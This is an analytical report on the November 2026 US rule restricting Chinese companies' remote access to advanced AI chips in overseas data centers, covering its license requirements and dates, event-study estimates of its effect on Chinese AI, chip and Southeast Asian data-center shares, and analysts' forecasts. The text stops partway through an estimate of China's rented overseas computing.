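# Market and supply-chain effects of the November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

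## What the November 2026 rule requires and whom it reaches

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much advanced American computing power Chinese companies can use outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has commented. The rule concerns AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 that data centers install by the thousand to train and run AI models.

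The rule creates two license requirements. One, the data-center license, applies anywhere in the world when covered chips will supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The other, the five-country license, applies to covered chips going to, or moving within, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also includes changes concerning the factories that make and package advanced chips. Most of the evidence on the rule's economic effects dates from its first three weeks, and much of it consists of forecasts.

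### Renting chips that China could not buy

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, and it has both tightened and loosened the limits since then. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The most advanced chips stayed off limits.

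Renting offered a way around this. A company in Malaysia might buy Nvidia servers and install them in a data center. A Chinese developer could then rent some of them, send its data and code over a network, train a model and download the result, while the chips and their owner stay in Malaysia. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an early case in which the Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. More recently, Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported for the Associated Press that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia.

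BIS had long interpreted its regulations as requiring no license for such rentals. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to two BIS opinions. In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Under this reading, an export occurs when hardware crosses a border or when someone abroad receives software or controlled technology, and neither happens when a customer logs in to a machine in another country and runs a program on it.

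Since 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or another listed country, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. (The ultimate parent is the company at the top of an ownership chain.) BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It had some reason to do so because, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, part of the requirement had moved within the regulations in January 2025 under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a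 license to buy advanced chips, but it could still rent them from a non-Chinese company there that had bought them.

Members of Congress called this a loophole. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access (using chips over a network without possessing them), and the House has passed it. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, existing controls do not clearly cover rented computing, and the bill would make BIS's authority over it explicit. BIS issued its rule before the bill became law.

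Diversion, in which someone ships chips to a permitted country and then physically moves them to China, is a separate problem. US officials suspect Megaspeed of this too. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have gone further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the rule after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. BIS uses the data-center license to address renting and the five-country license to address diversion.

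### The data-center license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached the new requirement to the chips and left the old opinions on cloud computing partly in place. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the text of the rule, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip when it has "knowledge" that the chip is destined for a data center that will give a listed company access to a significant volume of computing. (The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.) Each element of the license requirement has its own test.

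Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The authorities can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out, for example by not asking whom a data center will serve. BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries.

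The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The list has more than twenty members, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, but China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is the only one with a large AI industry. The rule also covers indirect access, so it still applies when a Chinese customer rents through an intermediary.

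"Significant" has a number. The line is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

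12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold. Nvidia's standard server holds eight, so this is about 95 servers, drawing just under one megawatt at full load. The number is lower for faster chips. It is 572 for a chip at 21,000 TPP, the ceiling below which BIS now considers sales to China case by case, and 334 for Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP. Leading developers train their models on clusters many times larger than any of these, so the threshold covers practically anyone training a large model but excludes small tenants.

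Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the fullest of the law firms' accounts, explains that BIS adds up computing across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by serving one Chinese customer from two linked sites with 500 H100s each. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest, and it names the aggregation method as a key subject for public comment.

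The license requirement also applies after a chip's first sale. Suppose a Thai data center imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later leases half of them to a Chinese AI developer. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer even though no hardware moves. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. This places a lasting limit on who can replace the first tenant, which affects both the owner and any bank that has lent against the building.

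The requirement applies abroad because of two features of US export law. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule, which puts chips made in other countries with American technology under US jurisdiction, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. BIS also removed the usual *de minimis* allowance, which exempts foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content. A chip built into a foreign-made server is still covered if a party knows of the prohibited use. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, is outside this control when shipped separately.

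The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat. China's largest internet companies run a lot of this software, and estimates of how much computing they could lose depend on how much of their rented capacity they use for it.

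BIS will review license applications case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal, so the requirement is not a ban. Nobody outside the government yet knows how many licenses BIS will grant or how quickly, so any forecast of the rule's effects depends on assumptions about both.

### The five-country license

A company now needs a license to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries, whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. BIS describes the five as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

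The rule excludes chips destined for companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the exclusion depends on monthly reports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has posted filing instructions with a warning that they may change. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the reports, and the exclusion depends on the final recipient or end user. On that wording, a locally owned colocation site, whose owner leases space and power to tenants, could still house an American tenant's chips under the exclusion.

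The exclusion covers only the five-country license. An American hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, can bring chips into Malaysia under it and still need a data-center license to rent them to a Chinese developer. A few cases show how the two requirements combine:

| Who receives the chips, and for whom | Data-center license | Five-country license |
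|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No | No, with reports |
| US hyperscaler in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | No, with reports |
| Malaysian cloud company, local customers only | No | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company, 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese cloud company in Japan, 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | No |
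| Japanese cloud company in Japan, 500 H100s rented to a Chinese AI developer, no linked sites | No | No |

Malaysian companies with only local customers lose the most relative to their American rivals. They must wait for a license that a nearby hyperscaler does not need, even though they have no connection with China.

BIS has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It is prepared to consider measures including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, lowering a country's standing in the US export control system, and placing the companies involved on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties to whom exports need special permission. A Chinese tenant that moves from Malaysia to a country outside the five would still face the data-center license requirement there, and might draw Washington's attention to that country.

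### Chip factories and packagers

The remaining controls concern chips designed in one country and made in another. A foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and packaging firms then assemble and test them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how both should check their customers. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

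Foundries and packagers had several ways to overcome the presumption. It did not apply if the designer held "approved" or "authorized" status. For other designers, a foundry or packager could rely on the characteristics of the chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes one such route, which required that the packaged chip contain no high-bandwidth memory and have fewer than 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029.

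The November rule leaves fewer of these routes open to designers without approved or authorized status. It affects designers in places that need a license for AI chips, and the routes a designer loses depend on where it is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The five countries have now joined that group, so a manufacturer may no longer be able to clear a product for a chip designer in Singapore or Malaysia as it did before. BIS says it is concerned about companies from certain countries using advanced factories in third countries. Foundries, including TSMC and Samsung, are responsible for the checks.

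The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. This changes little for most companies, but it restores earlier license requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries that the United States lists for security reasons.

### Dates

News reports disagree about when the rule began and what the grace periods cover. These are the dates from the official documents and the law firms:

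- 15 November 2026: the date on the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.
- 16 November: BIS filed the text for public inspection, and the press reported it.
- 19 November: the Federal Register published the rule, and it took effect.
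- About 19 December: the end of a conditional 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already on their way, if one counts from the effective date.
- 19 January 2027: comments close. The sixtieth day, 18 January, is a federal holiday.
- About 17 February 2027: the end of the 90 days in which data centers that already served companies from the listed countries above the threshold must obtain a license to continue.

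Tang reported that the rule took effect immediately on 16 November, three days before the actual date. The rule's 90-day period applies to existing computing services, not to pending chip sales, as Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Johnson also placed the restricted data centers in embargoed countries, but they can be anywhere, because the restriction depends on where their customers are headquartered.

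A data center that carries on without a license after the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", an unusual penalty that threatens its next delivery of chips more directly than its present business. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator with Chinese tenants therefore has to weigh both the cost of losing them and a possible dispute about past conduct.

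New shipments have needed licenses since 19 November, except those that qualify for the 30-day allowance. Existing rentals can run until February, so a Chinese company that lost rented computing in November lost it because a landlord or supplier acted before the deadline, or for some other reason.

### Three routes to markets

The rule affects Chinese AI shares most directly by reducing the computing available to Chinese tenants. A developer that can no longer rent the best chips abroad must use domestic chips or those BIS licenses for sale to China, or get by with less computing. Any of these may slow its models or raise its costs. The loss is smaller if BIS grants licenses freely or if much of the developer's foreign capacity runs recommender systems.

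A data center operator whose Chinese customers leave has space to fill and perhaps loans to repay. In the five countries, a non-American operator also needs a license for the chips it would use to serve new customers. American hyperscalers could rent some of the empty space, since the exclusion still lets them import chips there. That would reduce landlords' losses but shift business away from local cloud companies.

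Suppliers risk losing orders or having them delayed. When a data center postpones an expansion, Nvidia sells fewer chips, and the companies that make its memory, package its processors and assemble its servers get less work. A delay can hurt a supplier even if BIS eventually approves the sale, because the supplier books revenue when it delivers. But a server that does not go to a Malaysian cloud company may go to an American one, in Malaysia or elsewhere, and the manufacturer may sell just as many servers as long as chips are scarce.

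## How Chinese AI shares and other technology shares moved

Investors in Asia first responded to the rule on Tuesday 17 November 2026, the day after its release. By the close in Hong Kong, shares in five of the leading Chinese AI developers and cloud companies were down between 3.7% and about 7%, while shares in three Chinese chip companies were up 6% or more. In Malaysia, shares in two builders of data-center infrastructure lost almost a fifth of their value during the day.

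These share moves are consistent with the rule's expected effect on the companies' prospects. But Chinese AI shares had been falling since October, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned four days before the rule came out, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the fall the rule caused.

### Hong Kong before and after the release

The Hang Seng Tech Index tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run cloud businesses and develop their own AI models. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax are younger companies that depend almost entirely on their models. SMIC and Hua Hong are foundries, and Biren designs AI chips.

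| Closing move | 12 November | 13 November | 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng Tech Index | down 2.36% | down just over 3% | down 1.14% |
| Alibaba | down 6.76% | down over 3% | down over 5% |
| Tencent | down 2.64% | down about 3% | down 3.7% |
| Baidu | – | down over 3% | down over 5% |
| Z.AI | – | down 10% | down 5.3% |
| MiniMax | – | down over 8% | down 7.1% |
| SMIC | – | – | up over 6% |
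| Hua Hong | – | – | up nearly 8% |
| Biren | – | – | up over 8% |

The closing figures for 12 November come from the Chinese financial portal 金融界's *港股收盘：恒生科技指数跌超2% 阿里巴巴重挫近7%* (2026). *恒生科技指数跌超3%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫* (陈, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, covers the next day's session. For 17 November, the table combines two reports from the same newspaper, *港股持续调整，恒科5连跌 互联网股走弱芯片板块逆势爆发* (曾, 2026) and *恒生科技指数跌超1%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫，芯片股走强* (陈, 2026). More exact figures for three companies that day come from a Thai market report, RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นฮ่องกง*.

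Most of the Hang Seng Tech index's fall came before the rule. The index fell 5.6% in three sessions, from about 4,027 on 11 November to 3,802 on 16 November (levels worked back from published closes). On 17 November it lost another 1.14%, its fifth fall in a row, and Alibaba closed at its lowest since January 2025.

But the selling had nearly stopped on 16 November. By the same arithmetic, Hang Seng Tech fell at most 0.3% that day, and the broader Hang Seng Index rose about half a percent. The rule is the obvious candidate for what restarted the selling overnight.

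Z.AI fell 22% and MiniMax 34% in the two weeks to 20 November, according to The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026), which drew on Reuters. About a fifth of each decline came in the 17 November session. The two-week figures include at least a week of trading before the rule existed, so they do not measure its effect alone.

### Separating the rule from the market

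Economists use an event study to estimate how much one piece of news moved a share. They begin with how the share normally moves with its market, using perhaps six months or a year of daily returns from before the news. This gives them beta, the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and alpha, its average daily drift apart from the market. For the day of the news they then calculate:

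abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

The abnormal return is the part of a share's move that the market's move does not predict. A quick version of the method ignores alpha, which is close to zero over a single day, and sets beta to 1. The abnormal return is then the share's return minus the index's return.

Take Alibaba on 17 November. It fell a little over 5% while Hang Seng Tech fell 1.14%, so its abnormal return was about −3.9% or somewhat worse:

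−5.0 − (1 × −1.14) = −3.86

The same sum for 12 November, before the rule, gives:

−6.76 − (1 × −2.36) = −4.40

Alibaba therefore underperformed the index by about as much four days before the release as on the day after it. The choice of beta makes little difference. At 1.3, which would suit a share that swings more than the index, the two results are −3.5% and −3.7%. Because Alibaba had just had a similar fall without the rule, the fall of about 4% on 17 November does not by itself show that the rule had an effect.

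Tencent, by contrast, stayed within about half a percentage point of the index on 12 November and roughly matched it on 13 November, then fell 2.6 points further than the index on 17 November. Baidu also fell about as much as the index on 13 November, then at least 3.9 points further than the index on 17 November. Both companies had moved with the market during the Nvidia scandal and fell further than it only after the rule. This is the best evidence in the Hong Kong prices that the rule itself had an effect, but it is not conclusive, because Tencent was due to publish quarterly results on 18 November and some investors may have sold ahead of them.

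The rule's effect on Z.AI and MiniMax is harder to judge because their share prices are so volatile. Z.AI's abnormal return was about −4.2% on 17 November, against about −7% on 13 November. According to earlier National Business Daily headlines, the share fell more than 15% on 23 June and more than 10% on 8 September. In a full event study, an abnormal return would normally need to be about twice the share's usual unexplained daily movement to count as significant. A 4% abnormal fall would therefore be on the edge of significance for a company whose usual movement is 2%, but ordinary for one whose usual movement is 5%. The evidence for a rule effect is slightly stronger for MiniMax, whose abnormal return was −6.0% on 17 November against somewhat over −5% on 13 November, but the difference is small for such a volatile share.

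Alibaba, Tencent and SMIC are all large members of the benchmark index, so the rule moved the index as well as their shares, and subtracting the index's movement from a share's movement removes part of the rule's effect. Falls in several shares are also not independent evidence of that effect, because investors who want to hold less Chinese technology tend to sell many of these companies at once, whatever the reason.

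### How much investors already expected

Share prices respond to unexpected news, and the rule was partly expected. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported by 12 November that Commerce was about to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in other countries. The House had already passed a bill with the same purpose.

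Suppose the rule would cut a company's value by 10%, and a press report persuades investors that the rule has a 60% chance of being issued. The share price should fall by about 6% after the report, and by only about 4% more when the government confirms the rule. An event study of the confirmation day would then miss more than half of the effect.

There is direct evidence of such fears before the release. *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (China Money Network, 2026), which summarizes Reuters reporting from 13 November, attributes that day's fall in Z.AI and MiniMax shares to worry about access to American chips after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Investors feared tighter limits on remote use as well as on exports. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that agreement on restricting chip sales to China was growing in Congress.

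The fall on 12 and 13 November probably includes some early reaction to the rule as well as to Huang's departure. Estimates of the rule's effect on Chinese AI shares are therefore likely to be too small if they use 17 November alone and too large if they use the whole period from 12 to 17 November. Daily closes cannot narrow that range much, but minute-by-minute prices around the time of The Information's report might.

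### Other news in the same weeks

Several events that could move the same shares fell close together:

- Late October: Chinese AI shares were already in a downturn. CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026), published on 29 October, linked it to concerns about valuations and profits.
- 12 November: Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Reports of his departure had reached investors the previous evening in the United States, in time for the 12 November session in Hong Kong.
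- 16 November: BIS released the rule. President Trump left the same day for Asia, where, as Tang reported, he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile truce on trade.
- 18 and 19 November: Tencent and then Alibaba published quarterly results. AktienCheck's *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), from a German investor site, also placed the Trump-Xi meeting on 19 November.
- By 20 November: Nvidia had published strong results for its third fiscal quarter, and its shares had gone on falling.
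- 23 November: Nvidia's board reinstated Huang.

Jensen Huang's resignation matters most here because it affected both the AI industry in general and expectations about export controls. It followed reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former senior executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over chip diversion. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a New York Times report that US officials suspected Alice Huang of being a Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing rejects. Jensen Huang had been one of the most prominent opponents of strict limits on chip sales to China, so investors had reason to expect tougher policy after he left, regardless of what BIS did that week.

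The Nvidia CEO's exit also pushed down AI shares with no connection to China. Nvidia finances some of the companies that build data centers around its chips, and CNA's *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector concerns* (2026) described a fear that Nvidia's crisis would spread through this financing. Subtracting the Hang Seng Tech Index removes only some of this effect, because many companies in the index sell food delivery, cars or phones. An index of AI companies outside China would be a better control.

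The causes of share moves after 17 November are even harder to separate. Chan reported that Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, although Washington had approved some sales to China. Alibaba faced a shareholder lawsuit, and a US proposal would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models. The News International lists all three, along with the rule, as pressures on Chinese technology shares that week. For the Hong Kong market generally, the broker GF Securities also pointed to changing expectations of US interest-rate rises and the approaching end of lock-up periods, which stop early investors from selling newly listed shares.

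### Chinese chip makers

If Chinese developers can rent fewer Nvidia chips abroad, they may buy more Chinese ones. The 17 November gains in SMIC, China's main foundry for advanced chips, and Biren, whose processors compete with Nvidia's, fit this expectation well. Both shares rose strongly while the index fell, and SMIC outperformed the index by more than 7 percentage points.

Hua Hong's rise is weaker evidence because the company had just reported quarterly revenue and profit margins above its own forecasts. A Zhongtai Securities note that 曾 quotes credited demand for microcontrollers and power-management chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment and cannot replace an H100.

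Investors had also begun buying Chinese chip makers before the rule. By midday on 13 November, Cambricon, an AI chip designer listed in Shanghai, was on course to gain about 22% for the week, its best in six months, and its competitor Hygon was on course to gain 7%. Investors were already betting that access to Nvidia's products would worsen, and the rule strengthened that bet.

### Southeast Asian data centers and their builders

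Investors reacted more sharply in Malaysia, and the case that the rule caused the reaction is stronger there. Reuters' *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (Latiff and Kok, 2026) reported the first falls around midday on 17 November. Later that day, EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) and International Business Times' *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%* (2026) covered the largest losses, which were among smaller companies. All figures below were recorded during the session, and shares may have closed higher or lower.

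| Company | Connection | Fall during 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Holdings, Malaysia | Data-center infrastructure | nearly 20% |
| MN Holdings, Malaysia | Data-center infrastructure | as much as 19.35% |
| YTL Power, Malaysia | Nvidia's partner on AI infrastructure | nearly 10% |
| YTL Corp, Malaysia | YTL Power's parent | 8% |
| Frontken, Malaysia | Services for chip factories | 4% |
| Frencken, Singapore | Supplier to the chip-equipment maker ASML | 3.91% |
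| AEM, Singapore | Chip testing, works with Intel | 2.9% |

Shares fell further in companies that depended more on new data centers in the region. Frontken, Frencken and AEM serve the chip industry but do not build or run data centers, so their losses of 3% to 4% show roughly how technology companies less exposed to the rule did that day. YTL Power fell about 6 percentage points more than Frontken, and MN Holdings about 15 points more at its low. The comparison is crude because it mixes midday prices with a day's low and small companies with large ones, but a gap of 15 points is hard to attribute to general pessimism about AI.

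The builders' heavier losses also suggest that the five-country license was the part of the rule that worried investors. The license can delay new projects, which contractors depend on, even if no Chinese customer is involved, while landlords can keep earning rent from existing tenants, at least until the February deadline. The press had already reported the coming limits on remote access, but BIS had not singled out Malaysia in this way before the rule's release. That may be why investors in Malaysia did so much of their selling in one day.

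*Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026), in the Malaysian daily The Star, called the selling a "knee-jerk reaction" to the licensing news. Five shares fell far enough for the exchange to suspend intraday short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and buy them back the same day.

Other worries contributed. Southeast Asian data-center companies had expected closer scrutiny since the previous week because of Megaspeed, and The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the Malaysian industry already faced doubts about its financing and returns. Later in the week, after a New York Times report linked Alibaba to chips in Johor, the Malaysian state where YTL Power has its data centers, the company denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia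 GPUs* (2026). YTL's share price after 17 November is therefore weaker evidence of the rule's effect.

### Nvidia and its suppliers

Shares in companies that supply materials and equipment for data centers fell across Asia on 17 November. Latiff and Kok reported that Mitsui Kinzoku and Furukawa Electric fell more than 5% in Japan, as did Delta Electronics, Asia Vital Components and Auras Technology, which make power and cooling equipment in Taiwan. These companies sell to data centers worldwide, so a loss of orders in five countries would have to be severe to justify falls this large by itself. Investors were also cautious ahead of Nvidia's results. Lenovo, which makes servers as well as personal computers, fell 0.7% in Hong Kong, less than the index.

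Shares in Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese maker of the optical transceivers that connect servers, fell more than 5% on 17 November, but the rule may not be the only cause. They had already fallen more than 9% on 13 November, when Reuters reported that Washington was preparing a measure to bar imports of new Chinese transceivers, which would directly threaten the company's American sales.

Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% at the opening of trading on 12 November after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, then recovered to a loss of about 7%, according to Tangermann's *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (2026). AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026), an automated news summary, reports a closing loss of 4.34%. The shares continued to decline after the rule and the company's strong results. They fell another 3.7% on 20 November, and EconoTimes'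 *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the loss since the end of October at more than 29%.

Three days later, the board took Huang back, which it had ruled out only days before. President Trump had publicly intervened on Huang's behalf. Nvidia's shares rose by roughly 30%, according to Wong (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s return locks Nvidia deeper into US statecraft*, a commentary in Asia Times. On these figures, the shares were back to within about a tenth of their price at the end of October, although the rule was still in force and BIS had not softened it. The cost investors expected the rule to impose on Nvidia therefore explains only a small part of the November fall.

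## What equity analysts warned about Chinese AI stocks and Asian markets

On 20 November 2026, four days after BIS released the rule, the Pakistani newspaper The News International ran a headline about a "risk of 30% downturn" for Chinese AI companies. The 30% figure appears only in the headline, and the article does not identify who made the forecast, which shares would fall or over what period. The article draws on Reuters reporting and quotes one analyst, Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint Research, who gives no forecast for share prices.

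The 30% figure may come from a misunderstanding. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that on 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that growth in the company's cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%. The subheading of the News International article is also about cloud growth, so someone may have turned growth of 30% into a fall of 30%, though this is a guess. Either way, the figure has no author or method behind it, so it deserves less weight than an analyst's estimate.

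The named analysts were less specific. Two of their warnings came on 13 November, before the rule. Chelsey Tam, an equity analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that further limits on American chips could hurt Chinese companies with large language model businesses, according to China Money Network. Gavekal Dragonomics, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, considered tighter US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment a major risk to China's AI industry and thought they could arrive by the end of the year.

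After the rule, Shah said that closing the gap with the leading American models "before 2028, or even by 2030, looks difficult". He expected start-ups such as Moonshot AI, Z.AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek to suffer more than Alibaba and Tencent. His colleague Wei Sun said a week later that Chinese companies were delaying models and slowing their cloud expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The report's examples are Tencent's and Alibaba's own statements to investors, so Sun's warning adds little independent evidence.

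Shah and Sun study the technology industry and do not rate shares. In the press accounts, none of Shah, Sun, Tam or Gavekal gave a percentage for how far any share might fall.

### From lost computing to lost earnings

Shah expected the effect on training the most advanced models to be "far more prominent" than the effect on inference, which means running finished models for users. A large training run needs thousands of fast chips working together for weeks or months, and a developer that loses some of them must train a smaller model or wait longer.

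Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said.

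A company that releases a model late loses revenue if its customers leave for a better one. The risk is greater for Z.AI or MiniMax, which sell little besides their models, than for Tencent, which also earns money from games and payments. But if all Chinese developers slow down together, they are less likely to lose customers to one another and would lose them mainly in markets where American models compete.

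Delay also lowers the value of a company whose profits lie mostly in the future, because investors pay less for money that arrives later. If all its profits arrive *n* years late and investors discount future money at a yearly rate *r*, then:

new value = old value ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

At a discount rate of 12%, a one-year delay takes about 11% off the company's value, two years take 20% and three years take 29%. A 30% fall would require a delay of around three years in all future profits, much longer than the extra six months Moonshot expects between models. But the delays could add up over several models, and a start-up that falls too far behind may never earn the profits. The formula does not cover the risk of losing the profits entirely, which is probably larger for these companies than the risk of delay.

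For Alibaba, the company's own guidance allows a rough estimate of the loss. Its AI and cloud revenue was 61.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 53% on the year before. These are the possible figures for the same quarter of 2027:

| Growth over the year | Cloud revenue (billion yuan) | Shortfall against 53% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 93.3 | – |
| 45% | 88.5 | 5% |
| 30% | 79.3 | 15% |

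Cloud computing brings in less than a quarter of Alibaba's revenue, so the shortfall is between 2% and 5% of total revenue, assuming the rest of the company does not grow and ignoring sales between its divisions. This probably overstates the rule's effect, since a business growing at 53% a year tends to slow as it gets larger. Wu blamed the export controls for trouble with "next year's products and services" and mentioned uncertainty about supplies. He expected growth to return to 50% or more by 2028 and kept Alibaba's 2030 target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers.

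Profits could suffer more than revenue. If a company has to buy more chips and electricity for the same amount of computing, its costs rise even if its sales hold steady. Tencent's capital spending rose more than sixfold over the year, to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, and Alibaba's rose 60% to 50.5 billion.

To get from lower earnings to a share price, analysts often use the price-earnings ratio, which is the number of yuan investors pay for each yuan of expected yearly profit:

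share price = expected earnings per share × price-earnings ratio

Suppose analysts cut a company's expected earnings by 10% and investors, now less hopeful about its growth, pay 14 times earnings instead of 18. The share price falls by 30% (0.90 × 14/18 = 0.70), mostly because of the lower price-to-earnings ratio.

Analysts cut their actual forecasts by much less than 10%. By late November, they had lowered their forward earnings estimates for companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index by 2.5% from the October highs, according to *China's AI Bubble Has Burst* (Faisal, 2026). If the price-earnings ratio stayed the same, that would lower the index by 2.5%. For the index to fall 30%, the ratio would also have to drop by 28%. The rule accounts for only part of the 2.5% cut, because the companies had also just missed analysts' revenue forecasts by 1.1%, the biggest miss in two years. The index also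 includes companies outside AI, so the cuts for AI companies alone may have been deeper.

These estimates are the closest thing to a collective judgment by equity analysts, and they suggest a modest effect on near-term profits. They are less useful for judging Z.AI and MiniMax, whose investors are counting on profits many years away.

A steep fall in AI shares would spread to the rest of the Chinese market. Goldman Sachs calculated in October that AI companies account for 42% of the value of China's mainland and Hong Kong listings and 57% of trading in them, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026). If those companies lost 30% and all others stayed level, the whole market would fall by about 13%. But mainland shares had already lost $2.4 trillion between May and late October, as investors began to doubt that China's AI companies would make money and as high oil prices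 and bond yields weighed on shares worldwide. Anyone who predicted further falls in November was partly predicting that this trend would continue.

### How much computing China rents abroad

The damage depends first on how much of their computing Chinese companies get from data centers in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites these figures and adds that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand comes from Southeast Asia. Together they give the region's share of China's computing:

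2026: 23% × 2/3 ≈ 15%

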